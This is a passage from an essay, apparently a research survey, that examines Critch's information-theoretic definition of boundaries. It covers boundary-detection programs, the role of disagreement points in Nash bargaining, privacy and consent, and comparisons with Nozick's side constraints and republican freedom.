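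In each case, Beck and Ramstead ran the program at least ten times and reported the run that scored best on the program's own measure of fit and simplicity. They judged the results mainly by whether the labels looked sensible. They also say that this version is unreliable for prediction. It models all change in the summaries as linear, so it treats nonlinear effects as noise, and its labels soon become random once the measurements stop.

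Measuring a soft boundary requires an estimate of how much leaks directly between the environment and the interior, but the program assumes that nothing does. Given data from the device with the stray wire, it could satisfy this assumption by counting the memory as part of the boundary, or it could treat the wire's effect as noise. It also summarizes the boundary as a whole, without separating actions from perceptions. Its labels could still serve as candidates, but someone would have to make that separation before calculating infiltration and exfiltration.

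### Beyond toy systems

Work published in 2026 has extended these programs, but so far only in simulation. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* adds requirements to Beck and Ramstead's program, so that it looks for a boundary that both fits the measurements and does a certain job. In a simulated demonstration with weak data, the requirements became the main influence on the kind of surface the program found. If the data contain no information, the requirements alone determine the surface. That is acceptable for somebody designing a cup, who knows what the cup is for, but it would be a serious fault in a search for unknown agents, because the searcher would tend to find whatever she had asked for.

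Biehl and Virgo (2026), in *Towards chemistries in dynamical systems*, say that there is still no widely accepted formal way to describe organism-like structures, even in cellular automata such as the Game of Life. They list Beck and Ramstead's program as one proposal among several. Their own approach describes such patterns as if they were molecules that react with one another. An observer has to specify which patterns to look for, and in which positions and orientations. This works for the Game of Life's glider, which fits only one of the eight orientations they allow at each position. But a square block looks the same in all eight, so the method counts one block as eight. They discuss ways to avoid this, but all have drawbacks. For example, if the separate orientations are dropped, a glider has 16 shapes when it really has only two.

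Researchers tested all the programs described here in worlds whose rules they already knew. Zarncke says that his program doesn't yet find agents in real-world data, and LuValle and colleagues say that they haven't classified any living system. The best evidence about a real boundary still comes from experiments designed by people, such as heating the floor under ant colonies of different sizes, and in those the researchers chose the colony as the unit to study before they began.

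A useful next test would use a real system where the answer is known. Researchers could record two robots working in one room, remove the labels from the data, and test whether a program can work out which variables belong to which robot. Running the same software on both robots would repeat the solar panel problem, and leaving the room undisturbed for a day would repeat the constant weather problem. If the program failed, the researchers could push one robot's arm and see how much that helped.

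## Why might different agents agree to respect boundaries?

People easily recognise boundaries such as a fence or another person's skin, although programs struggle to find them in data. A traveller who knows nothing of local customs can see that a house has walls and a door, but not whether its owner likes visitors. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences for a similar reason. He argues that different observers can often check a boundary by counting bits of mutual information, but can only infer preferences from behaviour. He therefore expects boundaries to play a special role in agreements, even between agents who want very different things.

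### From counting bits to a norm

The argument depends on three premises: outsiders can observe boundaries, shared concepts make agreement easier, and groups of living systems tend to develop ways of respecting each other's boundaries. Critch argues for the first and calls the other two speculation, though he thinks there is a theorem to find.

He argues that boundaries can be observed because infiltration and exfiltration depend only on probabilities. Two observers who agree about how the world works and how to divide it into interior, boundary and environment will calculate the same number of bits, whatever either of them wants. But they might not agree about those things, and the count varies with both the division and the history distribution. Boundaries can also be hard to check in practice. Both formulas include the interior, so checking that nothing is leaking into a mind requires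 knowing what is in it, which is harder when the mind keeps its thoughts private. This is less of a problem for bodies and land, where anyone can see a wound or a broken fence, so the premise is safer for them than for minds.

The premise about shared concepts relies on the idea of a *Schelling point*, an option that people choose without discussing it because each expects the others to choose it. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the big clock. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch suggests that respect for boundaries is a Schelling point for living systems in general. Very different agents could all understand mutual information and causation, so they should find it easier to agree on preferences stated in those terms than on more idiosyncratic ones.

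Critch (2023), in *acausal normalcy*, applies this to civilizations that can never communicate but can reason about what the others would accept. He expects them to agree on norms about boundaries, among other things. To show that such norms are special, he compares "get my consent before entering my home" with a norm of copying each season's fashions. Many people find the fashion norm shallower, and he attributes this to the home norm being about a boundary, though he leaves the full argument for another time. A simpler explanation, which relies on preferences, is that burglary frightens people and makes them poorer, while wearing unfashionable clothes does not.

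Shared concepts also don't determine which norm agents will adopt. Anyone who can define a boundary can state both "respect every boundary" and "cross every boundary you can", and the two norms are about equally simple. The argument therefore depends on its third premise, about what happens in groups, to explain why agents would choose respect.

Hallgren (2023), in *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms*, argues that norms of respect for boundaries should spread, using poker as an example. A player can pretend to match a bet without putting in the full amount, to see how the others react. If the other players tolerate this, honest players will leave for a table where it isn't tolerated. Hallgren compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which groups of cooperators do better than groups of cheats.

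This works only if people can leave. A serf couldn't move to another manor whenever his lord broke the rules. The false bet also isn't a leak in Critch's sense, since it reaches the other players through their eyes. The example supports a norm against cheating, which may or may not involve boundaries.

Evidence from actual colonies is mixed. Clonal raider ants cooperate closely within the nest, but they raid the nests of other ants and eat the young. Critch's example is the Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics under which scientists should respect the autonomy of the people they experiment on. He thinks of science as a kind of superhuman intelligence and admires the report's directness about how science should treat human beings. But the report followed public outrage over the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades.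 Science had long flourished as a colony without developing this protocol by itself.

### What each side gets if the talks fail

Boundaries have a more definite role in bargaining theory. When people can make commitments or expect to meet again, game theory often allows so many stable outcomes that it predicts very little. Bargaining theory is meant to pick one of them.

John Nash's solution is the best known. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) lists the four conditions he imposed:

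- Changing the unit or the zero of either side's utilities makes no difference to the outcome.
- If the two sides are in identical positions, they get the same.
- No other deal would be better for one side without being worse for the other.
- Removing deals that the two sides wouldn't have chosen anyway makes no difference.

The solution that meets these conditions is the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains, as *Bargaining problems* explains. A side's gain is what it gets above the *disagreement point*, which is what each side would have if the talks failed.

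Suppose Ruth owns an orchard and Tom owns a cider press, and both value money in proportion to its amount. Together they can make $100. If they don't reach a deal, each goes home and makes $20 alone. If Ruth's share is x, the Nash solution maximises

(x − 20)(80 − x),

so x = 50, and they split the money equally.

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, points out that utility theory can't supply the disagreement point. Its standard axioms determine a person's utilities only up to a choice of unit and zero. If we ignored the disagreement point and maximised the product of the two payoffs, x(100 − x), Ruth would again get $50. But adding 40 to all of Tom's utilities, which wouldn't change any of his choices, would make the product x(140 − x) and give Ruth $70. So we have to measure gains from a fixed point that comes from facts about the world.

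Those facts can change during the talks. Suppose Tom says that if they don't reach a deal, he will break into the orchard and trample the crop. This would leave Ruth with a loss of $20 and Tom, after the cost of the raid, with only $10. If Ruth believes him, the product becomes

(x + 20)(90 − x),

so x = 35. Ruth gets $35 and Tom gets $65. The threat would cost Tom $10 to carry out and Ruth $40 to suffer, and his share rises by half the difference.

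A norm against crossing can remove the shift. If the neighbours impose a $30 fine for raiding an orchard, a raid would leave Ruth and Tom each $20 worse off, and the Nash solution returns to $50 each. With a larger fine, Tom's threat to raid would leave him with less than $50. A fence that made the raid $30 more expensive for Tom would have the same effect as the $30 fine.

Critch gives the example of a business negotiation in which somebody makes an unacceptable threat, and you might call the police instead of just going home. What the other side gets outside the talks then depends on what they did during them, a limitation Nash himself wrote about in 1953. A fixed disagreement point therefore requires somewhere safe to go when you walk away, which for many people is home. Critch suggests looking for this protection in three places: a strong physical barrier, an existing social convention,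 or a convention the parties would have chosen behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing which party each would be. He presents all this as research ideas, not results.

The veil of ignorance gives the norm only modest support. If the talks succeed, someone who doesn't know whether they will be Ruth or Tom expects $50 with or without the threat. The norm helps only if the talks fail, because Ruth and Tom then have $40 between them instead of a joint loss of $10. If one negotiation in ten fails, the norm is worth $2.50 to each of them in advance. People who dislike risk would value it more. But Tom already knows he has the crowbar, and he would lose by agreeing.

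### Threats without norms

Critch mentions another way economists deal with threats, the *coco value*, short for "cooperative-competitive". It needs no fixed disagreement point but assumes that the players can transfer utility to each other, for example as money. As long as Tom is free to raid the orchard, it also gives Ruth $35 and Tom $65, because it takes his threat into account instead of relying on a protected fallback.

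Diskin and Felsenthal (2007), in *Individual rationality and bargaining*, propose a new reference point. They say a player isn't being rational if he accepts less than the worst he could get from any efficient agreement, or less than he could get by acting alone. If Ruth and Tom are only dividing the cider money, every efficient agreement gives Ruth at least $0, so Tom's threats can't lower her reference point to −$20, however violent they become. This limits the effect of his threats, but she is still worse off than if he left her in peace. What she can get by acting alone also depends on whether Tom interferes, so the proposal needs something like a boundary too.

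Ruth could also make a threat. Suppose she can smash Tom's press, at the same cost to her and with the same harm to him. If both carried out their threats, each would lose $30, so the Nash solution is again $50 each, even without a norm. But if the talks fail, together they would be $60 down without the norm, instead of $40 up with it.

*The technology of liberalism*, an essay on what protects people from one another, quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asking what makes a boundary bind. A commenter on the essay argues that decent treatment depends much more on how widely the power to attack is spread than on the power to defend. The example partly supports this, since Ruth's ability to hurt Tom protects her share. But if she couldn't hurt him, she would need a fence, or neighbours who would enforce the norm for her.

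Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Critch's post, suggests that bargaining may continue at each stage of a conflict. If the cider talks fail and Tom picks up his crowbar, the two can still negotiate over whether he uses it. They now have $40 to divide, and a raid would leave Ruth with −$20 and Tom with $10. The Nash solution gives Ruth $5 and Tom $35, so she pays him $15 to stay out. If this deal fails too, they can negotiate another, with even worse fallbacks. On this view, there may be several boundaries at which the two sides could stop.

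In the discussion of *acausal normalcy*, the researcher Wei Dai asked why civilizations would agree on norms at all, when they could instead combine everything they want into one utility function. Critch replied that combining utilities is risky, and that the parties would need to decide whether, how and how far to do it. For example, suppose Ruth and Tom are dividing $100 and agree to maximise the sum of their utilities, but Tom has made himself care ten times as much about every dollar. The sum is largest when he gets all the money. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains instead, so multiplying Tom's gains by ten doesn't change the split. Critch cites Garrabrant's observation that adding utilities is more like having no boundary, and multiplying them is more like having one.

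This is a good reply to the suggestion that merging could replace norms. It doesn't show that the norms must concern boundaries defined by information leakage, since "multiply, don't add" is a rule for combining utilities. But the Nash product still needs a disagreement point, so the parties would have to settle who can invade whom before using it.

### Free will and privacy

Agents might also agree to respect boundaries because both sides value free will and privacy, which Garrabrant links to boundaries in *Boundaries vs Frames*. He starts with a physical boundary, which keeps objects in or out. If we consider only information instead of objects, what remains is the independence of the inside from the outside. In Critch's terms, low infiltration would protect free will and low exfiltration would protect privacy.

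Low infiltration protects someone from influences that bypass their senses, but not from being controlled through what they perceive, so its link with free will is weaker than it sounds. The sealed sensor-and-lamp device has no infiltration, but its switch always shows the weather of three steps earlier, so anyone who controlled the weather could decide every action the device took. People are harder to control, but a skilled liar also influences them through their eyes and ears without adding any infiltration. Infiltration doesn't measure whether the resulting beliefs are true or helpful. Critch proposes a separate norm for this, which is that if I let you affect my beliefs, you should give me true and helpful ones.

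The link with privacy is more convincing. If a woman tells a friend what she is thinking, the information leaves through her speech, which is an action, so there is no exfiltration. Reading her thoughts from a brain scan would be exfiltration. This matches the usual view that telling a secret is different from having it stolen.

Hallgren, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, gives an example of the value of privacy in bargaining. You are selling a computer and want between $500 and $800 for it. The buyer will pay between $400 and $600, and you would normally settle on about $550. But the buyer notices that you look pleased and pushes the price lower. Dennett thinks this kind of risk helps explain why people care so much about free will, because anyone who can predict your decisions can exploit them. Whether your expression counts as exfiltration depends on whether an unintended smile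 is one of your actions. This illustrates Garrabrant's complaint that some features of a boundary don't clearly belong to either side.

In a comment on Garrabrant's post, Chris Lakin, who wrote the plain-language account of Critch's definition, proposes duties for each of the two leaks. For infiltration, which he connects with sovereignty, the duties are to try not to let others control you and to try not to control them. For exfiltration, they are to keep your thoughts private by default and not to speculate about others' thoughts or invade their privacy. He marks the exfiltration duties as approximate.

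Each leak therefore creates a duty on both sides of the boundary, and the bit count doesn't show which side has failed. In the device with the stray wire, the infiltration is 0.31 bits at q = 0.5 whether the owner neglected the insulation or a stranger connected the wire on purpose. We would usually blame the owner in the first case and the stranger in the second. One could give the duty to whoever can prevent the leak most easily. For example, the woman behind the thin wall can't help hearing the coin fall, but the person tossing it could do so on a carpet. Applying that rule requires knowing how much of a burden prevention would be for each side. That depends on what they want, so we again have to consider preferences.

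Lakin's duty not to speculate also seems too strong. A host who guesses that a guest is tired and lets him go home early has done nothing wrong. Lakin sensibly takes a weaker position in a later post, *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (Lakin, 2024), where he treats low infiltration as a sign that nobody has pierced a boundary and says only that tracking exfiltration *may* also be useful.

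Sometimes a duty of privacy protects the person outside the boundary. In one of Critch's examples, Cory has violent thoughts about his friend David and keeps quiet about them because hearing them would make David feel threatened. Critch says we can see the boundary either as enclosing the violent part of Cory's mind or as enclosing and protecting everyone else. The information stays in the same place under both descriptions, but they differ on whose interests the boundary serves, and therefore on who could reasonably waive it.

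### What agents agree on and what they should do

Even if Critch is right that very different agents would tend to agree on respect for boundaries, it doesn't follow that they should. Critch describes a norm as something people agree is desirable, and says that what is common helps determine which norms they settle on, but people can be wrong about what they agree is desirable.

Critch uses the home to illustrate both boundaries and safe fallbacks in bargaining. In many countries, the police long treated a man beating his wife as a private matter. The walls of the house were an excellent Schelling point because they were easy to see and everybody knew where they were, and outsiders respected them. This left the wife without help, since the boundary that outsiders respected was the household's and not hers. Her skin is arguably a boundary too, and her husband had violated it, but the fact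 that both boundaries are easy to see doesn't help us decide which matters more.

A norm against crossing boundaries also doesn't determine where they should be. Suppose Ruth's grandfather had driven Tom's grandfather off the orchard and put up the fence. The fence would be just as visible, and respecting it would give Ruth the same $20 to fall back on. A disagreement point based on existing boundaries tends to preserve whatever people gained through earlier threats.

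Agreements may also leave out those who can't take part in them. A hen's skin is a boundary, but she can't threaten anyone or offer anything in a negotiation. If the reason to respect boundaries is that agents would agree to it, she is protected only if someone who can bargain cares about her. She is protected regardless if the reason is that a boundary matters to whoever is inside it, but that is a moral premise and doesn't come from information theory.

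In some cases, respecting a boundary seems wrong. A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (Lakin, 2023) suggests that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been right on most moral views. Lakin wonders in reply whether the theory needs a rule such as minimising the total number of violations. He dislikes this idea because it comes close to utilitarianism, but he isn't sure what to replace it with. The rule would also need to weight violations by severity, since breaking into a shed is less serious than breaking someone's skull.

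Critch says that the norms he describes are not laws of physics, that people break them all the time, and that readers should take time to consider whether they want such norms to affect their judgment. If readers can reasonably reject a norm that other civilizations accept, agreement is at most some evidence that the norm is good. That evidence might be fairly strong if the agents were very different and had reasoned independently, since they would be unlikely to share a prejudice. But they could still agree because they share an interest, as landowners do.

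The Belmont Report states its moral premises explicitly. It says researchers should respect people's ability to decide for themselves, protect those who are less able to decide, do good, and distribute the burdens of research fairly. A boundary could help apply some of these principles, for instance by showing when a researcher has bypassed somebody's decision, but it couldn't replace the others.

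### When boundaries keep people apart

A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 3a* makes a different objection. The commenter argues that boundaries help people cooperate so well that we have come to treat them as valuable in themselves, and that loneliness is the result. The commenter compares this to finding cars so useful for getting to places that we stopped getting out of them. Critch describes living systems that open up to each other as doing something "funky", which the commenter likens to calling it funky that people sometimes leave their cars.

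The commenter also gives cases where boundaries can't be the starting point. A baby grows inside its mother and acquires boundaries gradually over many years, and a dying person may lose them just as gradually. Two people locked in a tiny closet can't keep any personal space but still have to get along. So the commenter would ask which boundaries work well given our situation and goals, instead of taking boundaries as fixed and asking how to cooperate around them.

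Critch's formulas are less open to this objection than the slogan "respect boundaries". They put no limit on what passes through the senses or through actions, so a hermit and the host of a dinner party could have equally good scores. Pregnancy is a harder case, because the mother's blood affects the embryo without passing through anything we would normally call its senses. We could remove this leak by counting the placenta as part of the embryo's passive boundary, but we would be doing so because we already think pregnancy is all right.

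Critch gives examples of when opening a boundary is useful. One comes from the biologist Michael Levin's research on gap junctions, which are channels between neighbouring cells. When these channels open, cells can make decisions as a group, which helps an embryo build a body. Critch thinks the pattern of opening and closing could help us understand when people should let others change their preferences, which he regards as one way people cooperate. He also says that small crossings can be comforting. If an electrician repairing your house overhears you discussing a television series with your mother and joins in with a joke, you can laugh, and everyone learns that the small intrusion did no harm.

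Critch doesn't recommend isolation, and he could accept that boundaries are partly a means to cooperation. But this makes it harder to hold that boundaries are more fundamental than preferences, because people deciding whether a boundary should be open or closed have to know what they are trying to achieve together, and that depends on what they want.

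## Which crossings of a boundary are violations?

A *crossing* is any passage of influence through a boundary, and a *violation* is a crossing that wrongs the one inside. Critch proposes a test that doesn't require first asking what anybody wants. A crossing is not a violation if it proceeds in accordance with the decision rule of the one inside. His example is a pair of paramecia, single-celled pond creatures that sometimes join up and exchange DNA. Suppose Alex opens its membrane to Bailey in a way that lets Bailey's decision rule keep working, and that rule then leads Bailey to open too. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* treats this exchange as a crossing but not a violation.

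So the rule has to both choose the opening and survive it. Choice alone isn't enough, because cells generally let viruses in, much as they let in food. A commenter on Lakin's *Agent membranes and formalizing safety* can't see how the two cases differ without referring to preferences. Critch's test separates them, because food keeps the cell's rule going, while a virus may soon end it.

### A hatch that opens from the inside

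Counting bits doesn't separate welcome crossings from unwelcome ones. Suppose we fit the sensor-and-lamp device with a hatch that is open whenever its switch is on. While the hatch is open, the memory copies the weather directly, and while it is shut, the memory copies the sensor as usual. The switch is on half the time. When it is on, the weather supplies a full bit about the next memory that nothing in the device could supply, so

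infiltration = ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits.

The stray wire that acts at random half the time gave only 0.31 bits, so the device that opens itself leaks more than the one a stranger has tampered with. Anyone who can see the first device's switch knows when the weather is affecting its memory. With the second device, nobody knows when the wire will act, so it is harder to infer the memory from the weather.

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* defines a boundary violation simply as infiltration, which makes the hatch the worse violation of the two. Critch's test avoids this result only if "in accordance with the decision rule" means that the rule predicts the opening of the hatch, whatever then enters. The rule takes only V, A and P as inputs, so it can't predict what will come through.

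### The surgeon and the poisoner

A surgeon's knife goes through the patient's skin and changes her interior directly, so infiltration is high. She chose this using her own decision rule when she signed the consent form, and if all goes well that rule is running again by evening, so the surgery is not a violation on Critch's test. But the anaesthetic suspends the rule for several hours, so the test must require only that the rule survive the operation as a whole. She also chose only one particular crossing. If the surgeon takes a healthy kidney for somebody else through the same incision, he has plainly wronged her.

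A crash victim who arrives unconscious hasn't consented to treatment. But her decision rule is a function, so we can ask what it would have answered if someone had asked her. Most of us would accept that hypothetical answer as consent in her case. As a general principle this is dangerous, because anyone with a good enough model of you would never need to ask. There may also be no definite answer. If no possible history includes someone asking her, the history distribution gives 0/0, as it did for Emmy and the five-dollar bill.

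Poisoning is harder to classify than surgery. Guests at a dinner party breathe in each other's carbon dioxide. Suppose the host also puts a little arsenic in one guest's soup every week. In both cases, molecules reach the guest's blood through his lungs or stomach without his making any decision about those molecules. If we count the mouth and lungs as part of P, neither case need involve infiltration, and if we don't, both do. In both cases the guest was following his rule when he chose to breathe and to eat soup that smelled fine. The cases differ only in whether the rule survives, and a single bowl of soup hardly affects that, so one has to look at the whole year to see the violation.

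Evan Miyazono, commenting on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, asks which toxins you can feed someone, and how much, before it becomes a violation. His examples are the carbon dioxide in his breath, a little alcohol and a lot of alcohol, and he has trouble finding one rule that covers all three.

Robert Nozick had the same problem with risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974), he describes each person's rights as a boundary around that person. He considers a rule under which a risky act violates someone's rights if the probability of harm, multiplied by the size of the harm, reaches a set cutoff. But the tradition he works in holds that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, and a cutoff low enough to count the theft of a pin would forbid most driving.

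Small harms also add up. If a factory's smoke costs each of 200 million people twenty cents, the damage is $40 million, but no one loses enough to make suing worthwhile. Nozick would permit pollution when those who benefit could afford to compensate everyone it harms, and he thinks they should then do so. That seems a reasonable rule for smoke, but applying it requires knowing how much people mind the smoke.

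### What comes in through the ears

Persuasion and hypnosis, like a skilled liar's story, come in through P and so add no infiltration. Critch's decision rule covers everything the interior does in response to P, including how a suggestible man responds to a hypnotist's voice, so whatever the hypnotist makes him do accords with the man's rule, whether or not he agreed to the session. Hypnosis would fail the survival half of the test only if the hypnotist somehow broke the rule permanently. A commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* remarks that knowing others can hijack you only through the expected channels doesn't help much.

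Dalrymple proposes a related test that can count some sensory input as a violation. It uses a simplified model of a person in which influences pass only through the proper channels. An action pierces the boundary if it makes this model predict worse relative to the best model that lets influences cross anywhere. If the model had complete variables and the best possible decision rule, that shortfall would be Critch's infiltration. Because the model is simplified, it can also predict poorly when something unusual comes in through the ears.

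In the discussion of *Agent membranes and formalizing safety*, Dalrymple applied his test to cases listed by a commenter. Speech that merely distracts you probably doesn't pierce your boundary, but sounds would if they do damage or fall outside the conditions the model covers. Offering you a bad trade because you have just seen an advertisement definitely doesn't pierce it, though showing you the advertisement might. He calls this a weak point of the concept and wants further criteria for psychological harm.

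The weakness extends beyond advertising, because whether a crossing counts as a violation depends on how good the model is. A model that leaves out hypnosis would predict a hypnotised man badly, so hypnosis would count as a violation of his boundary. Once psychologists understood hypnosis and added it to the model, the same session would no longer count as one. Confidence tricks are so old that any decent model of people would already include them, so they wouldn't count as violations either.

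Nozick comes closer to explaining what is wrong with a confidence trick. He says you use someone merely as a means if they would have refused to deal with you had they known what you intended. This covers the trickster's victim, who hands over his money willingly and through the normal channels. But whether the victim would have refused depends on what he wanted, and the test for violations was meant to work without that information.

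### The brain scan

A brain scan takes information out without putting anything in, and a detailed one could add an enormous number of bits to the exfiltration. But a harmless scanner doesn't change what the woman inside it thinks or does, so her decision rule still works perfectly. Taken literally, Critch's test therefore gives no reason to object even to a secret scan. One would need a second test based on the situation rule, which predicts her surroundings without using information from inside her. Critch says that dual statements exist for that rule but doesn't spell out this one.

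Lakin says in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* that if you had a high-resolution scan of someone and could simulate it, that person would no longer be sovereign from your perspective. But by Critch's measure her infiltration would stay at 0, because infiltration measures what the environment adds once we know her interior, and a copy of her interior adds nothing. Her inward boundary would still count as perfect even if you tried a thousand requests on the simulation and then made only the one that worked.

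### A bullet and a lecture

The number of bits that cross a boundary doesn't measure the harm done. If the chance that somebody shoots a certain man today is one in a million, whether it happens carries about 0.00002 bits on average, and even less in a safer town. The bullet's exact path adds some bits about the wound, but the path of a tennis ball that hits him in the same place adds about as many about the bruise. An hour's lecture overheard by the woman behind the thin wall might run to 8,000 words. Even at one bit a word, that is thousands of bits of infiltration, though at worst the lecture bores her.

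People can also do terrible harm without crossing a boundary. Dalrymple thinks that destroying all of someone's food without touching their body almost surely doesn't pierce the boundary. He thinks keeping a cure from a dying person definitely doesn't, because failing to help isn't an impact in his sense. But he thinks enclosing a house in concrete with the owner inside probably does, because any normal model would predict that she can walk to the next street. If she were already a prisoner, more concrete wouldn't change the model's predictions.

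One reply in the same discussion is to extend the boundary to include property, including food. The commenter who had asked about food answered that the food isn't his property, because it belongs to a farmer. Another commenter suspects that any definition will be either so narrow that someone can be tortured or destroyed without piercing the boundary, or so wide that people pierce each other's boundaries all the time, as they would if the boundary enclosed a person's entire state. With a wide boundary, we would need implied consent to excuse these crossings, so consent, much more than the boundary, would determine which ones are violations.

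The number of bits that cross a boundary seems to be at most a clue to whether the crossing is a violation. A sudden leak into someone's mind or body is a reason to look more closely, but it may not be a violation, just as a broken window may only mean that the owner was locked out.

### What would a boundary protocol add?

Critch describes asking permission as a protocol for crossing the boundary of someone's personal space. For example, an employee who wants to hug his boss is expected to ask first, at least where people have a norm against touching without consent. Dalrymple says that without boundary protocols, an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop a surgeon's knife at the patient's skin, and neither the surgeon nor the patient could do anything about it.

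A crude protocol for the device with the hatch counts a leak only if it occurs while the hatch is shut. The hatch then adds nothing to the infiltration, but the stray wire still adds 0.31 bits. The protocol also catches some forged permissions. If a stranger's wire turns the switch on while the hatch is shut, the wire leaks into the next action, and that leak counts.

It doesn't catch a robber who says "open the safe or I'll shoot", because the threat goes in through the victim's ears and the victim opens the safe herself. A protocol for people would therefore need conditions on how someone came to consent, including what she knew and what would have happened if she had refused. It would also have to limit the permission to a particular crossing, so that consent to heart surgery doesn't let the surgeon operate on a kidney, and settle when she can withdraw it. A patient can change her mind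 on the way to the operating theatre, but the surgeon can't simply stop halfway through a heart operation.

Dalrymple said in 2024 that Critch's full vision of boundary protocols, if it worked out, would be strictly superior to his own vision of boundaries, but that he didn't see how to fill in the mathematical details and hoped Critch could show how. The hatch suggests that the main obstacle is deciding which permissions count, rather than writing a formula for permission. It is difficult to see how a formula could settle that without mentioning what people want.

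Sometimes even genuine consent may not be enough. Miyazono asks whether euthanasia is always a violation if bodily boundaries depend on the continuation of life. Critch's test gives a mixed answer, because the patient's rule selects the injection but doesn't persist after it. Philosophers are similarly divided. Nozick held that voluntary consent makes a crossing permissible, and that a person may let another do anything to him unless he has promised a third party otherwise. John Locke held that you can't give someone permission to kill you, because you have no right to kill yourself.

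Promises raise the opposite problem, because breaking one can wrong someone without seeming to cross any boundary. Suppose a ferryman leaves a party on an island, promises to return at six, and goes home instead. Nothing has crossed anyone's skin. In the comments on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, Lakin tentatively suggests that someone who makes a promise gives away a piece of herself, so breaking it is a kind of theft. That would make the ferryman a violator, but only by moving the boundary to wherever we already think the wrong occurred.

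### Whose boundary counts?

Miyazono also asks when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary. Unless we count the placenta as part of its passive boundary, a fetus has a lot of infiltration, which falls sharply at birth. But a premature baby in an incubator is no more developed than a fetus of the same age, so it would be odd if this drop determined what we owe each of them.

After birth, the problem is who decides what may cross the child's boundary. A two-year-old who screams at the sight of a needle has a decision rule, and by that rule she refuses the vaccination. The injection is therefore a violation on Critch's test, but most people think that her parents may choose for her at that age, though no longer by the time she is eighteen. She gains control of her boundary gradually, so measuring that control in bits would not identify her eighteenth birthday as the point when her parents lose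 the right to choose.

Near the end of life, the rule that describes a person can change. Suppose a man signs a paper refusing treatment if he loses his memory. Ten years later he has forgotten the paper, enjoys his days, and takes his antibiotics without complaint. Giving him the pills goes against the rule that described him when he signed but agrees with the one that describes him now. Critch asks for a single rule that fits a stretch of time, but here whether the treatment is a violation depends on which stretch we choose.

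When one boundary lies inside another, we also have to decide which one matters more. A tumour cell has a membrane, keeps itself alive, and has a decision rule, roughly to keep dividing. A surgeon who cuts it out ends that rule without the cell's agreement, but nobody objects, because we care about the patient's boundary and not the cell's. With a nation and its citizens, we often care more about the inner boundary. If a government tortures its people, its border is a poor reason for outsiders to stay out. Nozick thinks the case against aggression is stronger between individuals than between nations, because a nation contains individuals whom others might legitimately defend.

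A cell and a citizen are both bounded things inside larger bounded things, and the number of bits crossing their boundaries doesn't explain why we treat them so differently. Nozick would say that only individual people have lives of their own to lead. He denies that there is any social entity that makes a sacrifice for its own good. His view is disputable, but it is the right kind of explanation because it concerns whose life matters.

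### Lines that somebody drew

Some boundaries exist only because people agreed on them, such as a line between two fields that appears in the land register but not on the ground. Critch says that by "boundary" he doesn't just mean an arbitrary constraint or social norm, but he does want his concept to cover social boundaries. *Boundaries vs Frames* claims that one can very often express social boundaries as Markov blankets in a more abstract space.

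This method might work for the boundary between fields. Once the neighbours accept the line, they walk round it and keep their cows on their own side, so it shows up in the statistics. But it would show up just as clearly if somebody had forged the land register. And if the neighbours start trespassing every day, the line becomes harder to detect in the statistics even though there are more violations.

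Miyazono concludes that we must choose some boundaries according to preference. His examples are property rights and the sovereignty of towns, which are set by culture, law and custom and vary widely from place to place. He sees advantages in admitting this, because boundaries can still be useful when several definitions would work, and people can match them to existing law instead of enforcing only the part that a theory can derive. For preserving life, however, he guesses that natural boundaries may be enough.

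A commenter on *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, however, doesn't consider boundaries to be things that people "set" or "establish" at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on boundaries says it is deeply controversial whether they reflect the structure of the world or only the activity of our minds and our conventions.

Miyazono's division seems right for the easy cases. A knife in the heart kills in any society, and people don't need a custom to know where the skin is. But his hard cases (the fetus, euthanasia and the toxins) also concern the preservation of life. The natural boundary works well for identifying the killings that everybody already condemns, but most disagreements are about questions it leaves open.

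### Preventing violations by committing them

The philosopher William D'Alessandro has suggested that people working on boundaries should read the older philosophical literature to avoid reinventing it. He points to two traditions, one of which includes Nozick.

Suppose a mob is about to kill ten people in revenge for a crime, and the sheriff can calm it by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. If the rule is to minimize violations, counting worse ones for more, the sheriff should punish him. Lakin considered and disliked this rule, which Nozick had already named a "utilitarianism of rights". Nozick instead treats rights as *side constraints*, which limit what you may do in pursuit of any goal, including preventing other people's violations.

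A side constraint can look irrational because it forbids a violation even when committing it would prevent ten others. Nozick answers that people are separate. The ten would gain and the innocent man would lose, and no larger person exists for whom the gain makes up for the loss. This is a good reason not to add up lives as if they were one person's good and bad days. It is less clear whether this reason still holds when the alternative is a catastrophe, and Nozick says he hopes largely to avoid that question.

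He also asks why we shouldn't allow any crossing as long as the victim gets full compensation. Suppose Tom takes a crate of Ruth's apples without asking and leaves $30, the least she would have accepted. He would have paid up to $50. Ruth is no worse off, but Tom has kept the whole $20 gain. If he had asked first, she might have bargained for half of it. Some crossings also frighten people in advance, however much compensation they expect.

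Infiltration fits the view Nozick rejects, that violations should be minimised overall, better than his own view, that rights are side constraints on each person's acts. This is because infiltration is a total of everything that gets in, which is a natural thing to minimise. One could turn the measure into a constraint by forbidding each person to add to anyone's infiltration, but then someone would have to work out which person added which bits. The constraint would also leave out the most important fact in the sheriff's case, that the man is innocent.

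### The kindly master

D'Alessandro's other suggestion is republicanism, a philosophical theory of freedom. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) identifies freedom with not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. Republicans call such subjection *domination*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives the standard example of a well-meaning master who may whip his slaves whenever he likes but always leaves them alone. If freedom just means that nobody interferes with you, his slaves are fairly free, and a slave who learns to read his moods and stay on his good side becomes freer every year. Republicans find this absurd, because the master has the same power whether he uses it or not. Joseph Priestley argued similarly in 1769 that the power by which the people of England could make the lightly governed American colonists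 pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

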